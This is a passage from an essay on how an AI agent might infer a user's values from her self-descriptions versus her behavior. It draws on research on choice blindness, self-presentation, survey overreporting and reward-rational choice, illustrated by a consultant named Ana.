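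The article became a classic, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research program had continued its work. They had devised a way to do so, which they call choice blindness. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then hands over the chosen photograph and asks why the participant picked it. On a few trials, the experimenter uses sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. In the original experiment, participants noticed the switch at once on only 13 percent of those trials. On others, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

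Choice blindness has replicated, though the size of the effect depends on how researchers count detections. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore, who worked on a computer and typed their reasons, detected the manipulation immediately on 16.9 percent of trials. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people identified someone, and experimenters altered each person's identification twice. Participants detected 18.9 percent of the changes immediately, but 60.9 percent including those they reported later. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one in ten of the 87 adolescents noticed immediately, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Making the choice more personally relevant made no clear difference.

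Some of those who spoke up late may have claimed to notice only because the researchers' questions hinted at a trick. Others probably noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which measured participants' pupils as well as their behavior, concludes that many participants are not blind to the switch. Some detect it without reporting it, while others remember their choice too faintly to recognize that it has changed. So the low figures for immediate detection understate how much people know about what they chose, although these findings don't explain away the people who confidently defended the wrong face.

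Another problem, which Gregory Maio and James Olson raised in 1998, is that many values may be truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments for them. In their experiments, people changed their ratings of a value's importance after analyzing their reasons for holding it. The ratings were more stable when the researchers supplied supporting arguments beforehand.

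### Not knowing why and not knowing what

Those who trust stated values have a good reply to the stocking study. The shoppers' mistake about why they chose a pair doesn't show that they were mistaken about what they approve of in stockings, much less in life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that skeptics who cite the study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. The autonomy argument depends on what Ana endorses, and she can endorse staying home on Saturdays without knowing why she keeps leaving.

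This reply applies to less of what Ana says than she might expect. If she tells her agent, "I only go because I can't say no," she is making a claim about the causes of her behavior, which Nisbett and Wilson give us reason to doubt. Perhaps she goes because she enjoys the work. But if she says "don't accept any more Saturdays," the agent can follow her decision without believing her explanation.

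Choice blindness is harder to answer, because participants who missed the switch were wrong about what they had preferred as well as why. But most of these experiments involved choices that hardly mattered. In Singapore, participants were more likely to notice a switch when they felt sure of their choice. The switch also shifted their later preferences toward the face they believed they had chosen, but this effect faded within days or weeks. We might hope that people hold their principles more firmly than a momentary liking for a stranger's face.

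Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this in 2012. They gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements each person had already rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69 percent of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. Those who missed a reversal accepted as their own a moral position they had rejected a few minutes earlier. For them, at least, the distinction between not knowing why they value something and not knowing what they value does little to support trusting their answers. But ticking a box on a stranger's survey takes seconds and is very different from the kind of decision Moran has in mind.

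Maio and Olson's findings cause more trouble for Moran and Watson than for Frankfurt. Moran bases a person's authority on weighing reasons, and Watson defines values as aims that a person is willing to defend, so a principle that shifts as soon as its owner thinks about it fits neither account well. Frankfurt can accept such a principle because he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. But that makes it harder to see why an agent should defer to these volitions. Someone can still hold a value without having many arguments for it. Most parents would struggle to argue that their children matter, but nobody concludes that they don't care.

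A more radical doubt comes from the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), which defends the theory that people learn what they themselves think by interpreting evidence, just as they learn what others think. The only difference is that they have some extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images. If this is right, Ana could misread her own mind even as she writes that family comes first.

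This would weaken her sentence much more as a report than as an instruction. A person who orders fish may be wrong that she prefers it to chicken, but the waiter should still bring the fish. Ana's agent could likewise follow a clear instruction about Saturdays without working out what she really feels. But her essay contains no such instruction. She wrote it for readers who would never handle her calendar, and she sent the message about Saturdays to her sister.

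## The case for treating both as imperfect measurements

Ana hasn't written any instructions for her agent about this Saturday, but her essay and her calendar are both evidence of what she would want. A third view treats neither as decisive, because a person's values affect both what she says and what she does, but so do other things. Ana's essay and calendar both reflect how she ranks family and work, but the essay also reflects how she would like readers to see her, and the calendar also reflects the hours her firm expects. On this view, an agent should treat the two as imperfect measurements, work out how each one goes wrong, and then use both.

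### Ana on a scale from 0 to 10

The simplest version of this view uses one equation for every source:

reading = value + bias + noise

Bias is error that is in the same direction every time, as when a scale always shows two kilos too many. Noise is error that varies from one reading to the next. Averaging ten weighings removes most of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

Suppose 0 means Ana always puts work first, 10 means she always puts family first, and 5 means she ranks them equally. Her agent would put her at 9 based on the essay and at 4 based on the calendar. It assumes the essay score is 1.5 points too high because people flatter themselves in print, and the calendar score is 2 points too low because her job sets her hours. It also assumes the noise has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 2 for the essay and 1.5 for the calendar. All these numbers are invented.

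The agent first removes the biases, which leaves 7.5 for the essay and 6 for the calendar. Then it averages the two, giving more weight to the less noisy one. If the two sources' noise is unrelated, the most precise average weights each reading by 1 divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). The essay's weight is 1/4, or 0.25, and the calendar's is 1/2.25, or about 0.44.

estimate = (0.25 × 7.5 + 0.44 × 6) / (0.25 + 0.44) ≈ 6.5

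So Ana probably ranks family above work, though by less than her essay suggests. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is lower than that of either source alone. This figure only covers noise, so the estimate could be much further off if the agent has the biases wrong.

| Assumptions | Essay, corrected | Calendar, corrected | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
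| Same biases, equal weights | 7.5 | 6 | 6.8 |
| No biases | 9 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Calendar 4 points too low | 7.5 | 8 | 7.8 |

The assumed biases affect the estimate more than the weights do. Whatever weights the agent uses, its estimate must fall between the two corrected readings, which are only 1.5 points apart here. Doubling the calendar's assumed bias moves the estimate by more than a point.

An agent that is unsure how large a bias is can treat that uncertainty as extra noise. If it thinks the calendar is 2 points too low, with a standard deviation of 2, the calendar's variance rises from 2.25 to 6.25. The essay then gets about 61 percent of the weight, and the estimate rises to 6.9. The agent still needs a best guess for each bias.

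### Why two sources can't correct each other

The 5-point gap between the readings isn't enough to work out the bias in each. Ana could be at 9, if the essay is accurate and the calendar is 5 points too low, or at 4, if the calendar is accurate and the essay is 5 points too high. Any value in between fits equally well. More essays and more months of calendar would only give a more precise estimate of the gap between the two kinds of source.

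An observer with only one source is worse off. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for one kind of behavior in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model a user who repeatedly picks from several options, each with its own chance of success, and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds 60 percent of the time. A biased user recognizes only 80 percent of its successes and mistakes 10 percent of its failures for successes, so he thinks it succeeds 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. If he misperceives the other options in the same way, he will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options have those lower chances. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that such an observer similarly cannot determine what a person wants.

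Biechy and colleagues also show how an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's beliefs. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row and watches whether the user stops choosing it. This test may not work when the bias is a fixed misperception. Few people would also want an assistant that sabotaged their plans to see how they reacted.

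A third source helps, within limits. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) describes triple collocation, a technique earth scientists use to estimate how noisy each of three data sets is when their errors are unrelated. To correct for bias, though, they have to accept one data set as a reference and calibrate the other two against it. Suppose Ana's sister would put her at 7. If the agent accepts the sister's rating as its reference, the essay looks 2 points too high and the calendar 3 points too low. Without a reference, the agent has three unknown biases instead of two.

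### Comparing several values at once

Psychologists ran into the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so the scores reflect both. They recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

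Different measures of the same trait often disagree. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The classmates may have had a general opinion of each child and rated every trait to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. A researcher who had only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

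To apply this logic, Ana's agent needs to look at more than one value and more than one person. If she has also written that her team comes first, that her health isn't negotiable and that she never compromises on quality, she probably writes that way about everything, and "family comes first" is weaker evidence of what she values. If everyone at her firm works 60-hour weeks, her calendar mostly reflects where she works.

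Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations for why two methods might disagree. Both methods may be bad. One of them may measure something else, such as an employer's demands in the case of a calendar. Or the trait may not be a single thing. Ana might put her children's security above her job and her job above a Saturday at the park, so no single number would describe how she ranks family against work.

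### Asking people who know her

A third source is someone who knows Ana well. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire tested when other people judge someone's traits better than the person does. She predicted that people would be better judges of their own traits when these are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, and that others would be better judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence. Each of 165 participants gave a self-rating, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated them. To check the ratings, the researchers gave participants an IQ test, observed them in a group discussion, and filmed them giving a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, 2010).

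The results supported both predictions. They also suggest that flattery isn't the only problem with people's accounts of themselves. Vazire explains in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that people didn't consistently overrate themselves on traits like intelligence and attractiveness, and their friends often rated them more highly than they rated themselves. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so their ratings had almost no relationship to the truth. Subtracting 1.5 points from everyone's self-rating would not have fixed this. In the model's terms, these self-ratings were noisy and deserved less weight. Friends rated people generously but still ranked them in roughly the right order.

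The pattern has exceptions. *Believing in one's abilities* describes a series of later studies in which other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than that person did. But people were usually the better judges of their own ability to understand themselves and others, which is also desirable.

Vazire's two predictions conflict for values, because values are both hard to see and very desirable. In a 2010 discussion on the National Humanities Center's website, she suggested that the best judges of such traits are probably people very close to the person, since strangers and even friends have trouble detecting them.

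Researchers have tested this more directly by asking people to fill in values questionnaires about someone they know. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) reports a median correlation of 0.47 between people's own answers and those of people who knew them, compared with 0.51 for personality traits. So these informants know something about the person's values, though they often disagree with the person about how important a value is.

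Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), in *Value structure and priorities*, studied 210 pairs of people in Poland, mostly friends, spouses and romantic partners. On average, informants put the values in nearly the same order as people did themselves. But people rated caring for those close to them 0.97 points above achievement on a six-point scale, while informants put the difference at only 0.65. We would expect this if people flatter themselves, but also if informants go by what they can see. For example, a husband who sees his wife leave for the airport may not know that she regrets going.

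Ana's husband is therefore not an independent source. He sees her leave on Saturdays, so his judgment shares some of the calendar's bias, and if he has read the essay, it may share some of the essay's bias too. Campbell and Fiske noticed a similar problem in a study where staff members, teammates and the participants themselves all rated each participant. The staff's ratings agreed most closely with the teammates' ratings, partly because the staff had seen those ratings before giving their own.

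Informants also have interests of their own. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Who knows you best?*, that her lab had mostly stopped collecting ratings from parents because they were "useless." Parents tend to think their own child is brilliant and charming. Ana's husband might want her at home and so tell her agent that she longs to be there.

### Treating a statement and an act as choices

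Subtracting a bias and taking an average is a crude way to interpret an essay, since it ignores how Ana came to write it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a more detailed method, designed for robots that learn what people want. The method treats both statements and actions as choices from a set of options, and assumes that people choose approximately well. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so she presumably disliked what it was about to do. If she tells it "Do not go into the water", she could have told it to stay still, so she presumably wants it to go somewhere. Even an unmarked carpet in a busy house is evidence, because people must have chosen to walk around it.

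The probability that a person picks option *c* from a set *C* is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward function r stands for how much the person wants each outcome. The function ψ translates an option into the outcome it leads to, which is necessary because nobody wants a sentence for its own sake. The number β describes how reliably the person picks what she wants. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as it grows she almost always picks the best option.

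Suppose Ana can accept or decline a trip, and β is 1. Under the formula, she has a 27 percent chance of accepting if she prefers the Saturday at home by one unit, and a 73 percent chance if she prefers the trip by one unit. One acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers the trip by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7.

Her message to her sister fits the same formula. She could have written "I have to stop saying yes to Saturdays" or "I'm happy with my Saturdays." She has little reason to mislead her sister, so we set β to 2, which makes her about 7.4 times as likely to send the first message if she prefers being at home as if she doesn't. Jeon and colleagues multiply pieces of evidence together, so if the agent starts from even odds, one acceptance and one such message favor home by 7.4/2.7, or about 2.7 to 1.

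However, Ana has accepted eight times and declined once. By the same rule, those nine choices favor the trip by about 1,100 to 1, and the message only lowers this to about 150 to 1. But multiplying assumes that the choices are independent once we know what she wants. If she accepted all eight times because she was afraid of what the partners would think, the acceptances are closer to one piece of evidence than eight.

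The answer also depends on her options. If Ana expected the partners to punish a refusal, her acceptance is weak evidence of how much she wants the Saturday at home. Similarly, if a consultant with two children could hardly publish the sentence "work comes first," she would have written "family comes first" in the essay whatever she valued, and the agent should learn almost nothing from it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. An observer usually has to guess which options a person was considering, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong conclusion about what she wants. If the robot's model of the person is wrong in other ways, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The method requires an agent to state its assumptions about Ana but provides no way to check whether they are true.

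### Whether there is anything to measure

All of this assumes that Ana has a ranking for the essay and the calendar to reflect. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often construct a preference only when asked for it. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Anyone who talks about bias and noise shares the first umpire's view, but Slovic thinks the evidence favors the third's.

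Much of that evidence comes from gambling. In one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. The experimenters also asked players for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent set a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, whereas people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

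In another of Slovic's examples, people compared better air quality with a better computer, and 41 percent chose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that choosing made people look for good reasons, and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Writing an essay may similarly bring Ana's noblest reasons to mind, while a client's phone call may bring up others. If so, her essay and calendar could reflect different priorities without either being an inaccurate record of a ranking she already had.

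AI researchers have taken up this objection because developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have hardly examined whether those ratings are preferences at all. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped raters' stated preferences, and the raters didn't notice, much like participants in choice-blindness experiments.

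Noise alone can make stable preferences look inconsistent. If everyone slightly prefers the safer of two bets, 80 percent might choose it, but only 60 percent might price it higher when asked to value both, because prices are harder to get right. The two figures would differ even though nobody's preference had changed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to more than 700 experiments. Using the kind of data that earlier researchers had relied on, they found that 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

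When they used richer data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data, although some of their assumptions about noise may have been wrong instead. Choosing made people more cautious than pricing in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest, so subtracting a constant is unlikely to correct for the method of asking.

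A better reply is that constructed preferences tend to fade. Simon and colleagues (2008) report that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their starting point within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. This suggests that people had underlying preferences to return to.

Slovic is probably right about the numbers. Ana has no figure between 0 and 10 in her head, and she will make one up if her agent asks. He is less convincing about the ranking. His claim is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. His examples include jobs and careers, but Ana has been choosing between her family and her work every week for years. Still, an agent that asks her to rank them should expect its question to influence her answer.

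### Where the three views part

Ana's calculation clarifies what the three views disagree about. The 1.5-point correction for the essay depends on how much people distort their accounts of themselves, and the 2-point correction for the calendar depends on what logs leave out. The weights depend partly on which source better predicts what she will say and do. Someone who trusts behavior would give the essay a weight close to zero, and research can help show whether that is reasonable.

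Even with better numbers, the calculation would treat the gap between 9 and 4 as error, when it might mean that Ana has changed her mind since she wrote the essay or is failing to live up to it. Those who trust statements also object that an agent owes its principal more than a good estimate of her values. If Ana tells her agent to decline, they argue, it should decline, not average her instruction with eight past trips and accept.

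## How much audiences change what people say about themselves

In the worked example, Ana's agent took 1.5 points off her essay because people flatter themselves in print, but that number was invented. If the real figure is close to zero, the agent should have trusted the essay more, and if it is 5 points, the essay is weak evidence of what she values. Where researchers can check what people say about themselves, the distortion ranges from barely detectable to very large.

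### Why people perform

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of self-presentation in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). He compared social life to theater. People choose a "front" to suit their audience and drop it backstage, as waiters do in the kitchen. Goffman also distinguished the impressions people give on purpose, mostly in words, from those they give off without meaning to.

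One of his examples comes from the Shetland Islands. When a farmer's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland, she listened politely while he said how much he liked them, and watched how fast he lifted his fork to check whether he meant it. Shetlanders could also look through the window and see an approaching neighbor's face before he put on a smile for the visit. These checks only work while people don't know which behavior others are watching. Some neighbors realized they could be seen and started smiling a long way from the house. Ana does the same thing if she stays at the office until nine so that the partners see her there.

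Goffman didn't think that all performers are liars. Some are cynical about their act and others believe in it completely.

In 1990 the psychologists Mark Leary and Robin Kowalski divided impression management into two components, wanting to make an impression and choosing which one to make. People want to make an impression more when it will help them get something they value, and when others see them differently from how they would like. Which impression they choose depends on how they see themselves, who they would like to be, what their role demands, what the audience values, and what it already knows about them. The audience's knowledge keeps many people fairly honest. In a 1975 experiment by Barry Schlenker, people who expected to do badly on a test still described themselves favorably if their results would stay anonymous, but were more modest if others would see the results.

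The two components can conflict in Ana's case. She has a strong motive to impress the partners who will vote on her promotion, but "family comes first" seems unlikely to impress a firm that expects 60-hour weeks. Perhaps she was writing for other mothers, or perhaps the firm likes its consultants to sound humane. Her agent can't estimate how much she exaggerated without some idea of whom she had in mind.

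The psychologist Delroy Paulhus turned Goffman's contrast between cynical and sincere performers into a questionnaire. Its impression management items describe admirable conduct that hardly anyone manages all the time, such as "I don't gossip about other people's business" and "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." Its self-deceptive enhancement items are about confidence, such as whether people ever regret their decisions or are completely rational. Paulhus found that people scored higher on impression management when they answered in public than in private, but their self-deceptive enhancement scores showed no such difference. People who scored high on self-deceptive enhancement tended to be overconfident and to claim knowledge they didn't have.

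### Votes and church attendance

Voting is one of the few virtuous acts that governments record by name. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* reports that in two large American surveys from 2016, the share of people who said they voted was at least 15 percentage points higher than official turnout. Across 130 studies in 43 countries, the average gap was 13 points.

People who vote may also be more willing to answer surveys, so the gap between reported and actual turnout doesn't necessarily mean that about one person in seven lies about voting. Suppose 60 percent of citizens vote and voters are twice as likely as nonvoters to respond. Then 120 of every 160 respondents will be voters, and the survey will show a turnout of 75 percent, which is 15 points too high, even if everyone tells the truth. Enamorado and Imai note that scholars disagree sharply about how much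 of the gap comes from false reports and how much from differences in who responds.

Ansolabehere and Hersh, in *Validation*, matched individual survey answers to voting records in all fifty states and found that some nonvoters consistently said they had voted. Errors in the registration records could not explain this. Most of these nonvoters were engaged in politics. Someone who doesn't care about elections has little reason to pretend to have voted, so the false claim is still some evidence of what the person cares about.

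Church attendance shows a larger gap. In the 1990s Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared what people said with churches' attendance figures, and also counted cars in parking lots. About half of the Christians who said they attended weekly probably didn't, according to Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024). Lohr (2025) points out in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?* that polls alone can't establish how many people attend, because they don't include respondents' true attendance or any answers from people who refused to take part.

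*Religious Worship Attendance in America* (Pope, 2024) used location data from about 2.1 million smartphones, collected over 47 weeks before the pandemic. Pope counted a visit if the phone was at a place of worship on that religion's main day, and classed people as weekly attenders if they attended in at least 36 of the 47 weeks.

| Attendance | What people say in surveys | What phones recorded |
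|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |
| At least monthly | 30% | 21% |
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |

Some worshippers leave their phones at home, and Orthodox Jews may not use them on the Sabbath. But 87 percent of the attendees Pope surveyed said they always or almost always take their phones to services. Even if the other 13 percent never did, the weekly attendance figure would rise only to about 6 percent. Counting visits on any day of the week gives 9 percent, which is almost certainly too high because it includes parents dropping children off at preschool.

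In the bottom row, people apparently underreport going once a year instead, though surveys tell them to leave out weddings and funerals, which phone data can't exclude. The sociologist Philip Brenner has argued that when people who overstate their attendance are asked how often they go to church, they answer whether they are churchgoers. That would explain why people overstate weekly attendance the most, since many religious people think a churchgoer goes every week.

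### When words start to cost something

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay "hypothetical bias." To measure it, they need people to reveal what something is worth to them. In one method, researchers ask each person for the highest price they would pay and then draw a price at random. Anyone who offered at least that much has to buy at the drawn price. This makes it best for people to tell the truth. If Ana values a lamp at $40 but says $60, she may have to buy it for $55, and if she says $20, she may miss a chance to get it for $25.

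In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical and real payments. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21 percent, and by more for expensive products and specialty goods. The overstatement was about 10 percentage points larger when people were asked indirectly, by having them choose among products that differ in price and other features, a method many marketing experts recommend.

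Other reviews report much higher figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found that stated amounts averaged 3.2 times actual ones. The ratios ranged from 0.7, where people paid more than they had said they would, to 11.8. Part of the difference may be because Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods, while earlier reviews concentrated on public goods.

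Audiences explain only part of this overstatement. A person answering a hypothetical question can also forget that she has a budget. If vanity were the main problem, hiding the price among other features should have helped. Ana's agent can conclude from these studies that people overstate when their answers have no consequences, and that the amount varies too much between topics for one standard correction.

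In Daniel Batson's experiments on moral hypocrisy, which he began publishing in 1997, each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who didn't exist. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The participants decided alone and were told that the other person would think the assignment was random. Most gave themselves the better task, though very few of them said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

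In the next experiment, Batson gave participants a coin and a note saying that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of those ten got the better task. A fair coin would favor at least nine of ten people only about 1% of the time. Yet the participants who flipped rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't flip rated theirs. Labeling the sides of the coin to make the winner clear made little difference. When Batson placed a mirror in front of participants, those who flipped took the better task only half the time.

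The samples were small, but the mirror result suggests that the coin-flippers were performing for themselves, since nobody else was watching in either version. They wanted to think of themselves as fair without giving anything up. People could do the same in a private diary.

### Questionnaires for catching flatterers

Psychologists have tried for decades to identify people who flatter themselves more than others, using social desirability scales like Paulhus's, which many of them call "lie scales." Someone who claims never to gossip is probably lying, so the claim is meant to be a reason to discount the rest of what she says. But a few people really don't gossip, and the scale gives them the same score as people who lie about it.

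*Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) tested this against behavior, using 41 samples with 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played an economic game. In the simplest game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to somebody else. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* cites an analysis in which players gave away about 28 percent on average. Lanz and colleagues reasoned that high scorers on the scales should give less than other people if they are boasters, and more if they are as good as they say.

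Neither happened, as the overall correlation was 0.04, with 0.07 for imaginary money and 0.02 for real money. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure a mix of boasting and virtue and that researchers should stop using them. For example, in one of the experiments in their collection, people with high impression management scores were more generous with imaginary money than with real money, which looks like boasting, but they were also less likely to cheat on another task.

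*Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception* (Uziel, 2014) reports a study of 70 pairs of people who knew each other. Acquaintances confirmed the self-descriptions of people who scored high on impression management, but not of those who scored high on self-deceptive enhancement. Uziel thinks the first group are self-controlled people who try hard to get along with others, and that the second have a grand view of themselves that doesn't impress people who know them well. So an agent that marked Ana down for sounding too well-behaved could easily be penalizing her for good conduct.

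A better way to detect self-flattery is to compare a person's description of herself with what others see. Leising et al. (2016) filmed 201 people doing 17 tasks, including telling a joke, singing a song and complaining to a neighbor about loud music. Participants then watched their own video and rated themselves on 46 adjectives. They also rated four strangers, and four other strangers rated them. Participants counted as self-enhancing if they described themselves more favorably than one would predict from how they rated others and how others rated them.

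This measure predicted people's ratings of their own intelligence about as well as their intelligence test scores did. Self-enhancers also exaggerated most on the items that sounded best, and hardly at all on neutral ones like driving faster than the speed limit. Statements about values are therefore likely to be exaggerated, because almost every value sounds good.

Correcting for self-enhancement barely raised the correlation between self-rated and tested intelligence, from 0.26 to 0.27. Self-enhancement also had a correlation of 0.26 with self-rated intelligence, so it accounted for about 7 percent (0.26²) of the variation in people's self-ratings. Most of the remaining 93 percent was also unrelated to intelligence. Because self-enhancement and tested intelligence were roughly unrelated, removing self-enhancement from the self-ratings multiplied their correlation with tested intelligence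 by only about 1/√(1 − 0.26²), or 1.04.

| Correlation of flattery with the self-rating | Share of differences due to flattery | Factor by which a perfect correction raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 7% | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 1.67 |

A correction is worthwhile only near the bottom of this table. Leising et al. suggest that flattery might matter more where people have stronger incentives, as in job applications. An essay that the partners will read before a promotion vote is closer to a job application than to a paid laboratory session.

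### Strangers reading online profiles

In 2010, Mitja Back and his colleagues tested whether people use social network profiles to present an idealized self. They saved the profiles of 236 young people in the United States and Germany before telling them what the study was about, so that no one could edit their profile first. Each owner described their personality as it was and as they would ideally like it to be. In the American sample, four friends also described each owner. About ten strangers then read each profile and rated its owner's personality.

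The strangers' impressions matched the owners' actual personalities moderately well. The correlation was 0.41 for openness and 0.39 for extraversion, and weakest for neuroticism, at 0.13. Once Back and his colleagues took the owners' actual personalities into account, the owners' ideals explained almost nothing more about the strangers' impressions.

This is reassuring up to a point. In the German sample, "actual" personality was measured only by the profile owners' own questionnaires, so someone who flattered themselves on both the questionnaire and the profile would have looked accurate. The participants were between 17 and 22, and their friends could post on their profiles and would have noticed an invented personality, whereas nobody can post comments on Ana's essay. Extraversion is also easier to see in photographs than whether someone ranks family over work.

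### Private messages

In Goffman's account, Ana's sister is an audience too, although Ana's message to her seems more reliable evidence of her values than the essay because Ana had no public to impress. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined whether the values people express in private chats depend on whom they are talking to.

Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs, each with one person or group. A language model rated every conversation on Schwartz's ten values, leaving out any value it found no evidence for. The researchers built an average profile for each relationship from 70 percent of the conversations, then assigned each remaining conversation to the relationship whose profile it most resembled.

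The method matched 36.8 percent of the conversations correctly, compared with the 23.0 percent expected from guessing. This roughly doubles the odds of a correct match, from about 0.3 to about 0.6. The method did better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants. It was still wrong most of the time, so people's values don't change completely from one chat to the next.

Before seeing any results, participants had answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement toward one person than toward another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system on the direction of the difference 71.2 percent of the time. For each one-unit increase in the difference the system detected, the odds of a participant agreeing more strongly rose by a factor of 1.78. The researchers had asked mainly about the largest differences the system found, so agreement on subtler ones could well be lower.

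One participant had worked on two group projects, and he showed more power and less benevolence in the chat for the one he led than in the chat for the other. A different participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, so his score reflects the group's topic as much as his values. Another said that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. The model also made mistakes, such as taking a joke between a participant and his mother literally.

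Koo and colleagues don't treat any of these profiles as more authentic than the others, and they warn against assuming that what someone expresses is a noisy measurement of an underlying trait. Their participants were mostly students who chose which chats to share, so the numbers may not apply to a consultant with two children. The general finding probably does apply, and it means that audiences shape private message logs too.

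Ana may not be misleading her sister. Perhaps the two of them usually complain about work together, and with a colleague she would talk about how well the last trip went. Her agent can't tell from one message to one person whether that is the case or she has a settled wish to stop. If she has also told a partner at the firm that she wants to work fewer Saturdays, the agent should take that much more seriously, because the partner is the person least likely to want to hear it.

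### Memoirs, websites and stated principles

Leary and Kowalski's point about what an audience already knows also applies to more formal self-presentation, such as memoirs. Family and former colleagues who read a memoir can contradict its author about who said what at a meeting, but not easily about why she resigned. So although motives matter most for a value model, readers have more reason to doubt a memoir about its author's motives than about public events, even before considering errors of memory.

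Personal websites let their owners control everything on the page. Vazire and Gosling found that owners flattered themselves a little on these sites, while Back and his colleagues found no sign of idealization on social networks. The presence of friends on social networks may explain the difference, though the two studies covered different people and different kinds of page. A website is easy to change, so a statement that has stayed up for six years through several redesigns deserves more weight than one that went up last week before a job search.

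Stated principles are hard to check because they are so general. If Ana writes "family comes first," no colleague could prove her wrong, since she can always say that a particular trip was for her family's sake. But if she writes "I don't take calls after six," anyone who phones her at seven can find out whether it's true, so she would risk embarrassment if it were false. An agent reading someone's principles should look for statements that other people can check this easily.

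### Idealized portraits as evidence of aspiration

If the agent decides that Ana's essay describes a better mother than she is, it might still keep the essay as evidence of the mother she wants to be.

Even a flattering self-presentation can be evidence of what a person values. People can present themselves as admirable in many ways, and in Leary and Kowalski's model their choice depends partly on who they would like to be. Ana could have written about resilience, or about what her career teaches her daughters. The nonvoters who claimed to have voted were mostly people who cared about politics, and even Batson's coin-flippers cared enough about fairness to flip a coin. If Brenner is right, someone who exaggerates how often she goes to church shows that being a churchgoer matters to her.

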